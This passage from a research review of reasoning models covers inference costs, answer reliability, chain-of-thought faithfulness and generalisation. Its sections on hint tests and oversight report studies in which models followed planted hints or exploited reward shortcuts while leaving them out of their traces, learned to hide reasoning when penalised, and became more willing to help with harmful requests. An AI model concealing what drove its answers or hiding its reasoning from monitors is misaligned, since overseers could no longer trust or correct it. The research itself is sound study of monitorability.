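| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

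On average, GEPA gained 9.6 points and GRPO 3.7, although GEPA used about a sixth as many attempts. GEPA used most of its attempts to validate candidates, and needed only 79 to 737 training attempts to find its best prompts. The GRPO runs in the table used LoRA, but training all the weights gave a similar result.

GEPA's largest gains came on the two document tasks, where the useful lessons are easy to put into words. For HotpotQA, one of its prompts included an instruction to use the second search to look for facts missing from the first, instead of rephrasing the question. On AIME, GRPO's gain was more than twice GEPA's. General advice may help less with long calculations, which would make GEPA a weaker substitute for reinforcement learning on the mathematics problems that most studies of reasoning use. The six-point gap is uncertain, though, because the AIME test has only 30 problems.

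The number of attempts is only part of the cost. GEPA also has to run a model that rewrites the prompt, and the finished prompt adds input tokens to every later call, whereas GRPO adds none. In the formula, GEPA lowers C_train and raises m, which is a good trade when caching makes prompt tokens cheap.

### What traces cost in use

Turning on reasoning usually leaves the price per token unchanged. OpenAI's enterprise rates are the same for all reasoning levels unless OpenAI states otherwise, and *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lists Grok-4.20 at $2.50 per million output tokens with or without reasoning. The total cost rises because the model generates more tokens. Users also wait longer, as Meincke and colleagues found when they prompted models to reason step by step.

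Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, analysed 151 sets of results from 27 model configurations on seven benchmarks. In the runs with reasoning, the trace accounted for a median of 94.7% of the total cost. They scored the value of reasoning as the accuracy gain in percentage points divided by the ratio of tokens written with reasoning to tokens written without it. A gain of five points for five times as many tokens scores 1, which they treated as breaking even. That threshold is arbitrary, since one more correct answer may be worth far more in medicine than in a quiz.

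Their scores show how much the benefit of more reasoning varies by task. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the scores imply that GPT-5.2 wrote three to four times as many tokens at medium effort as it did without reasoning, and gained between four and five points. At the highest effort, it wrote about 20 times as many tokens as it did without reasoning and gained about six points. The next table shows the gains from raising the effort, with token ratios calculated from the same scores.

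| Model and test | Change in effort | Tokens multiplied by about | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, AIME 2025 | Medium to highest | 2.3 | +2.3 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU-Pro | Medium to highest | 5.9 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.2, LiveCodeBench | Medium to highest | 3.3 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPQA Diamond | High to highest | 2.7 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | High to highest | 1.6 | +2.4 |

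The two falls in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. On GPQA Diamond, 1.7 points is three or four questions. Even if accuracy stayed level, the user paid about three times as much for no improvement. Wani and colleagues recommend starting at medium or high effort and going higher only if a test on the developer's own task shows a worthwhile gain.

*GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of thinking, found that models' token use rises roughly exponentially with the difficulty of the question. Models waste tokens by writing too much on questions that need little or no working. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones overall, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions, where a longer trace is unlikely to help if the model doesn't know the fact.

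Long reasoning traces can also be unnecessary for tasks that involve matching texts rather than working out an answer. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) tested six models on retrieving relevant documents, with default reasoning and with reasoning disabled. Four did as well or better without reasoning, while generating 54% to 96% fewer tokens. The two Qwen models did worse, so a developer would have to test a model before concluding that it doesn't need the trace.

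Input makes up more of the cost in agents, which make many calls and resend a growing history each time. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down the cost of coding agents at list prices for Kimi K3, an open model. At low effort, cached input made up 89.9% of the tokens but 26.8% of the cost, while output made up 3.6% of the tokens and 53.6% of the cost. Cached and uncached input together cost nearly as much as output, so savings on both input and output matter.

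Developers who run open models on their own hardware may pay far less per token. Wani and two colleagues at Lenovo, which sells such hardware, measured costs on a server with eight GPUs and found that cloud prices were 2 to 26 times higher, depending on the model. Their calculation assumes that the server stays busy, and one that often stands idle would cost much more per token.

### When the cheaper model costs more

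A model with a lower price per token can cost more to use because it uses more tokens. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight models on nine tasks and compared every pair. In 21.8% of 252 comparisons, the model with the lower list price had the higher total cost. Gemini 3 Flash's list price (input plus output) was 78% below GPT-5.2's, but running it on all nine tasks cost $643, compared with $527 for GPT-5.2. In a May 2026 revision with 12 tasks, Chen and colleagues found reversals in 32% of comparisons.

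A model with a lower price per token can cost more to use if it writes more reasoning. One contest problem asks for the chance that someone who has won a prize in a small lottery has won the grand prize. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both solved it correctly with a similar method. GPT-5.2 wrote 461 tokens of reasoning and a 562-token answer, which cost about 1.4 cents at $14 per million tokens. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 11,749 tokens of reasoning and a 586-token answer, which cost about 3.7 cents at $3 per million.

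When Chen and colleagues left the cost of reasoning tokens out of the nine-task comparison, the average number of reversals per task fell from 6.1 out of 28 to 1.8. This is strong evidence that reasoning tokens cause most of the reversals. Their most extreme case, in which Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as the higher-priced Claude Haiku 4.5, is less informative because Haiku seems to have run without extended thinking. The cost of a single query is also hard to predict, because one run used up to 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens as another run of the same query.

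Total cost still does not reflect whether the answers are right. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) divides the total cost by the number of correct answers on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, so the cost per correct answer includes the money spent on wrong ones. Each model below ran at its default effort, which is medium for GPT-5.6 Terra and high for the two Claude models.

| Model | Correct | Average cost per call | Cost per correct answer | Most expensive call |
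|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28 of 30 | $0.023 | $0.025 | $0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 137 of 150 | $0.070 | $0.077 | $0.53 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 of 30 | $0.216 | $0.216 | $1.99 |

Fable 5 cost about nine times as much per correct answer as Terra, and its additional correct answers cost even more. Running all 30 problems on Fable cost $5.78 more than on Terra and produced two more correct answers, at $2.89 each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of a correct answer, and a difference of two problems may be due to chance.

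Moon also ran Sonnet 5 with the effort explicitly set to high, which is already its documented default. Accuracy barely changed, but the average cost rose by one cent per call, or about 15%, so developers can't rely on the documentation alone to predict costs.

### Falling prices

The price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling quickly, but estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another of 24.5-fold for MATH-500 but 3.2-fold for AIME 2024.

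Competition has also reduced the extra charge for reasoning. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that the price per token of reasoning models fell from 83 times to 0.51 times that of ordinary models within two quarters, and attributed the drop to DeepSeek-R1.

Falling prices make it harder to recover the cost of training. Suppose a developer makes 500,000 calls a year with the 1,000-token prompt. At a constant $1 per million tokens, distilling the prompt saves $500 a year and recovers the $200 training cost in about five months. If the price of equally good models fell smoothly at the MATH-500 rate, by a factor of 24.5 each year, the savings over all future years would total only 500 / ln 24.5, or $156, and the developer would never recover the $200. At the slower AIME rate, the savings would total about $430, which would still cover the cost.

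This calculation assumes that the developer would otherwise keep switching to cheaper models and reusing the prompt. Developers can often reuse a prompt on a new model, but they have to repeat distillation from the new model's weights. When Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3-8B, unchanged, GPT-4.1 mini's average score rose from 53.0% to 62.0%, compared with 65.2% for prompts written for GPT-4.1 mini itself.

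## Reliability of the answers and of the stated reasoning

The cost per correct answer depends on how often a model is right, but a user may also need to know whether it would be right again. Reliability includes whether the model reasons each time it should, whether it is right each time, and whether its trace reflects what determined the answer. A high score does not show that a model reasons each time it should, since some of the models that Twist and colleagues finetuned on chemistry answers became more accurate as they stopped writing valid traces. The other two aspects need separate measures.

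### Right once or right every time

Pass@k needs only one correct response, so it hides unstable answers. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k responses are correct. With c correct responses out of n,

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If a model solves the school problem in five of six attempts, its pass@1 is 83% and its pass@4 is 100%, but its pass^4 is only 33%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, clause order or picture layout. Family pass^4 is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct responses. The table gives results in percent for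 some of the 18 models.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 60.9 | 25.6 |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%. If a model had an independent 3% chance of error on each response, it would get all 16 responses for a family right only 61% of the time. If it always failed the same 3% of questions, scattered across the families, it would pass about 89% of families. The best models are closer to the second case. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@1 and pass^4 are almost equal, so it gets nearly every question either always right or always wrong. Taking a vote over several responses can't correct errors that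 a model makes every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six attempts, and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

These figures overstate how often models fail at everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model got wrong. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading an image. People got 90.8% of the original questions right on a single try, but nobody tested whether they would be right every time on repeated tries.

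More thinking mainly made the models more consistent. Gemini 4 Carbon solved at least one question in every family at both low and high effort, but high effort raised its family pass^4 from 63.1% to 80.5%. The score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, and only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. However, Gemini 4 Neon did no better at its highest effort than at low effort, and Meincke and colleagues found that asking ordinary models to reason step by step could make them less consistent.

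Correct reasoning steps do not guarantee a correct answer either. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases, mostly from small models, in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of them, the model reached the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

### Sensitivity to wording

Users also expect the same answer when they reword a question. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with its worst prompt and 45 percentage points higher with its best. According to the same review, instruction finetuning raises average performance but leaves most of the sensitivity to wording.

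Instruction tuning can make a model more sensitive to changes in the prompt. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) compared ways of weighting the prompt and response tokens in the finetuning loss. Models trained with the conventional loss were often more sensitive than the base model, and they were the least sensitive in only one of 15 combinations of model and data. Giving response tokens less weight reduced the sensitivity.

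Reinforcement learning does not remove sensitivity to the prompt either. Olmo-3-32B scored much lower with an unfamiliar prompt. Varied training data can help. *RoParQ* (2025) finetuned small models to reason about paraphrased questions, which made them about as consistent as larger models.

It is less clear whether thinking before answering makes a model less sensitive to wording. *Humanity's First Exam* offers the closest evidence. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one question that the model ever got wrong. Different models tended to fail the same question, so sensitivity to small changes may not explain these failures. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which was probably just harder. The variants could also change the picture or the correct answer, so they don't test wording alone. More thinking may have raised the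 family scores simply by reducing random mistakes.

### The hint test

To measure faithfulness, a tester needs to know something that influenced the answer. In the hint test, the tester plants an influence on purpose.

1. The model answers the question without a hint and gets 1,251.
2. The tester asks again and adds "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is 1,002."
3. If the answer changes to 1,002, the tester counts the hint as having influenced it. Other cases drop out.
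4. A person or another model checks whether the trace gives the professor's opinion as a reason.

The faithfulness score is the share of changed answers whose traces acknowledge the hint. If a hint changes 50 answers and 20 of the traces acknowledge it, the score is 40%. Some answers would have changed on a second attempt even without the hint, so careful testers correct for chance. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

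A trace can pass this test and still leave out other influences. Models also write unfaithful traces without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and justify it differently each time. Thinking models were generally more faithful, but not entirely.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. In one version, they reordered the options in a prompt's examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". According to *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ley, Tanneru and colleagues, 2024), this pattern heavily influenced the models' explanations, which systematically failed to mention it.

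In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave thinking models six types of hint, ranging from a friendly suggestion to an answer supposedly obtained by unauthorised access. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a news report on the study, when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used the same six categories on 12 open models and found rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Scores also depend on how the traces are judged. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, and 98.9% under a procedure that searched for key phrases first and used a panel of models for unclear cases. Comparisons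 within one study are therefore much safer than comparisons between studies.

The rate at which traces acknowledged influential hints depended heavily on the type of hint. It was 79.4% for hints that claimed unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% for hints that the model had chosen the answer before. A rougher keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of final answers, so a user who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

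In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (October 2026), Dhoot, Hao and Roe tested eleven models on science questions that each model could normally answer. They compared how often a model chose the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint with how often it chose that answer when given no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. Results for closed models are less certain because a summary of a reasoning trace can omit a hint that the full trace mentions.

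### Faithfulness by training route

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared instruction-tuned models, models distilled from R1 and models trained with reinforcement learning. They used tasks where step-by-step reasoning often helps little, such as commonsense questions, and had each model answer before and after writing out its reasoning. The answer changed in 65% of cases for the distilled models, 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for those trained with reinforcement learning.

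The distilled models depended on their traces, partly because they had become poor at answering without them. On CommonsenseQA, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 19% before its trace, no better than guessing, and 86% after it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size scored 87% before and 86% after. The models trained with reinforcement learning changed their answers about as rarely as the instruction-tuned ones, but their changes were more often corrections.

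In the same study's hint test, the hint was either a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. The table gives faithfulness scores in percent, first on CommonsenseQA and then on GPQA.

| Model | Route | Professor | Metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 2 / 11 | 1 / 1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 33 / 43 | 41 / 17 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation | 42 / 46 | 2 / 0 |
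| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 42 / 41 | 72 / 33 |

Both kinds of thinking model acknowledged hints far more often than the instruction-tuned model, which almost never did. But these models differ in more than their training route, and most scores are still below 50%.

A trace can also influence the answer without being faithful. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, confidence in the hinted answer rose over the course of traces that never acknowledged the hint, so these traces helped to produce the answer but left out a cause. In QwQ-32B, confidence was high from the start even in traces that openly acknowledged the hint, so those traces had little effect on the answer.

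Dhoot and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing one model, Olmo-3-32B, at four stages of its training, on 100 questions with simple hints. The model was most likely to follow a hint after supervised finetuning on traces, but also most open about it. It often worked out the correct answer, then stated that the hint conflicted with it and that it would follow the hint anyway. The next stage, which trained the model to prefer better responses over worse ones, made it follow hints less often. When it did follow one, though, it was more likely to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own. Reinforcement learning reduced hint-following further and left the rate of concealment about the same.

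Whether reinforcement learning makes a model use its trace depends on the task. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a trace of T tokens off after each token k and made the model answer at once. They then calculated

CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

where p_k is the probability of the model's final answer after k tokens and p_T its probability after the full trace. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If a model already gives 1,251 a probability of 0.95 before any working and 0.96 afterwards, its score is close to zero.

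They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 logic, mathematics and puzzle tasks, rewarding only the outcome. The score fell on 19 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. In most of those cases the trace was probably unnecessary rather than deceptive. On tasks where the trace had little influence and explained little, training the model to answer directly worked about as well as training it to reason. On tasks where the trace mattered by either measure, the model trained to reason was about 18 points more accurate.

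On eight tasks with scores near zero, finetuning on 64 traces from o3-mini before reinforcement learning raised the final score from about 0.05 to 0.4. Larger sets of traces also tended to raise accuracy, which suggests that the student model learned an approach from them that reinforcement learning alone had not produced.

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tracked how easily a second model, the monitor, could tell from the trace whether a hint had changed the answer. Their score multiplies the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches by the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears. Training on mathematics raised the score, averaged over two models, by 0.11 in the first 300 steps, then lowered it by 0.04. Training on instruction-following raised it by 0.17 and then by another 0.03. Higher accuracy did not reliably go with more informative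 traces. Adding a stage of instruction-following after other training raised Qwen3-4B's best score from 0.54 to 0.64, so a developer can improve the traces by choosing different training data.

Prompt distillation is harder to compare because the prompt is no longer in the input once a developer has trained it into the weights. Researchers therefore can't use an ordinary hint test to check whether the prompt's influence is stated in the trace.

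### Trying to train for faithful traces

Ley and colleagues tried three ways to make reasoning traces more faithful. They scored a trace by how much the answer depended on it, which penalises a model that can answer without writing out steps.

- **Prompting.** They put examples of faithful reasoning in the prompt. This usually raised faithfulness but often lowered accuracy.
- **Finetuning.** They trained models on their own most faithful traces. On a set of logic questions, this raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's faithfulness from 0.40 to 0.51, while accuracy went from 47% to 43%. On algebra problems, faithfulness did not improve.
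- **Editing activations.** They looked for parts of the network whose internal activity predicted faithfulness, and pushed that activity in the faithful direction as the model ran. Faithfulness barely improved and accuracy fell.

Later methods put faithfulness into the reward. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a trace if it helps a second model predict how the model that wrote it would answer a changed version of the question. For the school problem, the change could be removing the professor's remark. If the model writes in the trace that it relied on the remark, its new answer is easier to predict. This training worked better than prompting, but the improvement did not extend to hints against an answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues added their measure of the trace's influence to the reward, which increased that influence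 without reducing accuracy.

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning often made the stated reasoning of models that work with images less faithful. When the reward also required the stated reasoning to support the answer, the models learned shortcuts to satisfy it instead of learning to tell valid reasoning from invalid.

### Overseeing a model through its reasoning

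Some safety researchers hope that people, or other models, can read a model's trace and stop a harmful action before it happens. This works only if the trace contains the reasoning behind the action and the reader recognises the danger.

The best evidence for this hope comes from hints that are hard to use. Dhoot and colleagues gave models hints that pointed to an answer only after a calculation, such as modular arithmetic. For most of the eleven models, the rate of following hints without acknowledging them fell close to the level with no hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but almost always acknowledged them. This fits the theory that long calculations need written steps. But the experiment doesn't show whether the models were unable to use the hints silently or were less willing to use them after working them out openly.

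The models also tended to write out their use of a hint when they could have used it without writing out any reasoning. This is encouraging, but further training could remove a habit that the models don't need.

Simple influences are harder to catch because a model can, for example, follow a professor's opinion without calculating anything. Even a perfectly faithful trace would not mention a harmful side effect that the model never considered, so the reader would have to foresee it.

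Outcome rewards ignore the trace, so training on them may make the written reasoning a less accurate account of how the model reaches its answer. The evidence is mixed. The trace's influence on the answer fell on about half of the tasks that Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tested, but Xiong and colleagues saw early improvements, and concealment in Olmo-3 barely changed during reinforcement learning.

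The objection is strongest when a shortcut earns the reward. Young reports that when Yanda Chen and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning and the models learned to exploit hints, their traces mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) also found that ordinary reinforcement learning can raise reward while traces under-report the use of shortcuts. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes addressing faulty rewards by having another model analyse scored responses and describe what the reward seems to favour. Training then uses this description to encourage traces that discuss it.

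Penalising a model for traces that reveal bad behaviour is riskier. Dhoot and colleagues cite evidence that this can teach a model to hide its reasoning while the behaviour continues. Developers who want to keep traces useful for oversight therefore have a reason not to include the monitor's output in the reward.

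## Generalisation to new tasks and harder problems

A model that reasons well on one set of problems may fail on others that differ in length, rules or subject. A longer version of the school problem might chain together ten fractions instead of one. A version with a new rule might ask for every number in base eight. Chemistry would be a new subject for a model trained only on mathematics. A method can help with one of these changes and not the others, so researchers need to test each change separately.

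### Worked examples and taller stacks

In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether worked examples in a prompt can teach a general procedure. They used Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging blocks one at a time. In the easiest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack, so the model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order given. The examples solved problems with 2 or 3 blocks, and the test problems required stacks of 3 to 20 blocks. The table gives accuracy in percent on 261 such problems.

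| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 19.1 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 21.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| Examples that justify each move | 15.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Examples of a method for any Blocksworld problem | 37.1 | 37.1 | 51.3 |
| Examples of a method for building one stack | 40.6 | 24.5 | 59.3 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models matched patterns in the examples instead of learning a procedure, and that only very specific prompts helped much. The claim about prompts is too strong, since the general method helped GPT-4 nearly as much as the specific one and helped Claude 3 Opus more. Accuracy fell sharply with every prompt as the stacks grew, which is better evidence that the models were matching patterns.

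GPT-4-Turbo did better on the coin-flip task, where its accuracy stayed above 90% until the problems reached about 30 steps. But worked examples soon stopped helping when it had to join the last letters of longer lists of words or simplify longer arithmetic expressions. The arithmetic used only single-digit operations, and the model got all 118 possible operations right when given them one at a time. Stechly and colleagues infer that accumulating errors can't explain the failures. However, a model simplifying a long expression also has to copy the rest of it correctly at every step. With a 2% chance of a copying error per step, it would have only a 55% chance of completing 30 steps without a copying error.

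These were ordinary models, released before thinking models learned to check a plan and backtrack. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) attributes this kind of failure partly to the examples, which encourage a single line of reasoning when the puzzle requires trying several. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, models copied the style of the examples but often missed the solution. Blocksworld may also be a poor guide to planning in general. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), which tests models with thinking on and off, argues that they have two distinct planning abilities.

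### Changing the rules after training

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares finetuning with reinforcement learning on two tasks. The first is a version of the Game of 24. During training, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. The second task is following directions through city streets. The model trained with compass directions such as "north" and was tested on relative ones such as "left".

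Both methods started from the same finetuned version of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and used equal amounts of computation. The table shows the percentage of card games solved, or of navigation steps that were correct, under the new rules.

| Task | Before | More finetuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
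| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Reinforcement learning also helped when the appearance changed but the rules stayed the same. Reinforcement learning on black cards raised accuracy on red ones from 23.6% to 41.2%, while more finetuning lowered it to 13.7%.

Reinforcement learning produced only small gains on the card game's new rules, and the model still failed about 85% of the time. The gains also depended on feedback from a program that checked each answer and let the model try again. Accuracy under the new rule rose by 6.0 points with up to ten checks, but by only 0.5 points with one. Reinforcement learning needed some finetuning first, because the original model's responses were too disorganised to earn rewards. It also could not fix a model that had already overfitted to the old rule.

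The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% in navigation looks too complete to be a loss of skill. A model that can still find the route but keeps answering "north" would also score close to zero. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, using the card game and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In Sokoban, they trained models on the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", then gave them prompts that assigned a number to each move. The models failed, but when the scoring program accepted the old words, they did almost as well as on the original puzzles. They could still solve Sokoban but had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed during training.

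Lin and colleagues fixed this by giving the moves random names in each training example and stating the names in the prompt. They also trained some models on worked steps. The table shows the percentage of Sokoban puzzles that Qwen2.5-7B solved.

| Training | Original puzzle | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid and two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, fixed prompt | 98 | 0 | 19 |
| Answers only, varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 9 |
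| Worked steps, fixed prompt | 100 | 80 | 28 |
| Worked steps, varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 69 | 10 |

Finetuning on varied prompts was enough for the model to handle new rules. It also needed worked steps to handle harder puzzles, and even then it solved only 40% of the hardest ones. Across both tasks and two models, finetuning on worked steps with varied prompts beat reinforcement learning in 23 of 24 tests with changed rules or harder problems.

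Lin and colleagues establish that much of the failure on new rules came from the training prompts rather than the finetuning loss. Their result does not show that finetuning can replace reinforcement learning, because the finetuned models learned from worked steps that Qwen3-8B produced after reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Reinforcement learning also did badly in one of the comparisons, where Llama-3.1-8B solved only 43% of the original Sokoban puzzles.

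### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone and tested it on other subjects. They finetuned one copy on correct reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B and trained another on the same problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Finetuning improved some kinds of reasoning but damaged coding and instruction-following, while reinforcement learning improved nearly everything. A survey of more than 20 released models showed a similar pattern, although those models also differed in many other ways.

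Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) replied in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that such experiments often stop too early. They finetuned the same base model on 20,480 correct traces, also generated by Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, the model was better at mathematics but worse at following instructions, much as Huan and colleagues had found. After eight passes, it outperformed the base model on all the tests in the table (scores in percent).

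| Test | Huan: base | Huan: finetuned | Huan: GRPO | Ren: base | Ren: finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 | 14.7 | 66.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 44.1 | 63.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 | 37.5 | 55.1 |
| IF-Eval (instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | 64.2 | 68.9 |
| HaluEval (spotting false claims) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 | 54.7 | 72.8 |

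The two studies report different scores for the same base model, so their test settings differ too. HaluEval questions need a yes or no answer, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 2.3% therefore probably means most responses did not contain an answer in the expected form. This fits one of Huan and colleagues' examples, in which a user asked for a resignation email and the finetuned model filled its response with words such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively".

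After training on mathematics alone, the finetuned model, which has 14 billion parameters, also improved from 10.7% to 68.6% on ACPBench, a test of planning. The GRPO model reached 65.4%. Some of this improvement may also come from giving answers in the right form.

Ren and colleagues found that performance on unfamiliar subjects often dipped early in training and then recovered. Responses were longest around the dip, when the models tried many unproductive approaches, and became shorter as accuracy improved. Repeating examples also helped. With the number of updates held constant, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA Diamond, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. Clear overfitting appeared only after 16 passes with a high learning rate that never decreased.

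Poor training data can have the same effect as stopping early. When Ren and colleagues replaced the traces with short human solutions of mixed quality, coding accuracy fell from 37.5% to 20.4%. The choice of teacher also matters. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that students fitted traces from a newer version of DeepSeek-R1 more closely than traces from GPT-OSS-120B, but did worse on reasoning tests after training on the R1 traces. Those traces often branched into redundant lines of thought, and filtering out the ones that branched most raised average accuracy on five tests by 3.6 points.

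Software bugs can also make finetuning seem to generalise worse than it does. The bugs that Limozin and colleagues found lowered the accuracy of finetuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU-Pro from 49.8% to 43.8%, although nobody has shown that they affected the experiments by Chu and colleagues. Even with correct software, running GRPO after finetuning on mathematics raised the average on three tests of science and general knowledge from 52.4% to 59.9%. Most of that gain came from GPQA Diamond, where the finetuned model had scored no better than chance.

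Ren and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-14B-Base on traces for Countdown, a game like the Game of 24 with a changing target. The traces contained trial and error and checking, but hardly any mathematical knowledge. Accuracy rose from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME 2024 and from 44.1% to 53.0% on GPQA Diamond. Finetuning on real mathematics solutions without the exploratory trace gave only 17.0% on AIME 2024. The model must have supplied the mathematics itself, so training on the game seems to have brought out a way of searching that the model could apply to knowledge it already had. The same traces barely helped InternLM2.5-20B, a weaker base model, which went from 1.7% to 2.3%.

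A habit of persisting can also carry over to tasks where developers don't want it. Training on long mathematics traces made all three models that Ren and colleagues tested more likely to comply with harmful requests. After this training, the model gave a justification for helping in 67.3% of responses, such as that the information was "for educational purposes", compared with 6.3% for the base model and 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the traces.

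### Why training on a model's own attempts forgets less

Part of generalisation is keeping old abilities while learning new ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated tasks. Reinforcement learning left its earlier abilities almost unchanged, while finetuning to the same accuracy on the new task damaged them. They explain the difference in terms of KL divergence.

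1. A model forgets more the further training moves its responses on the new task from those of the original model. The measure is D(p₀ ‖ p_θ), where p₀ is the original model and p_θ the trained one. In a small image-recognition network, this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method they used. In the language models it accounted for 71%.
2. A task usually has many solutions, and some are closer to the original model than others. Suppose a model solves the school problem by halving and tripling 30% of the time, solves it by multiplying by 3/2 10% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise.
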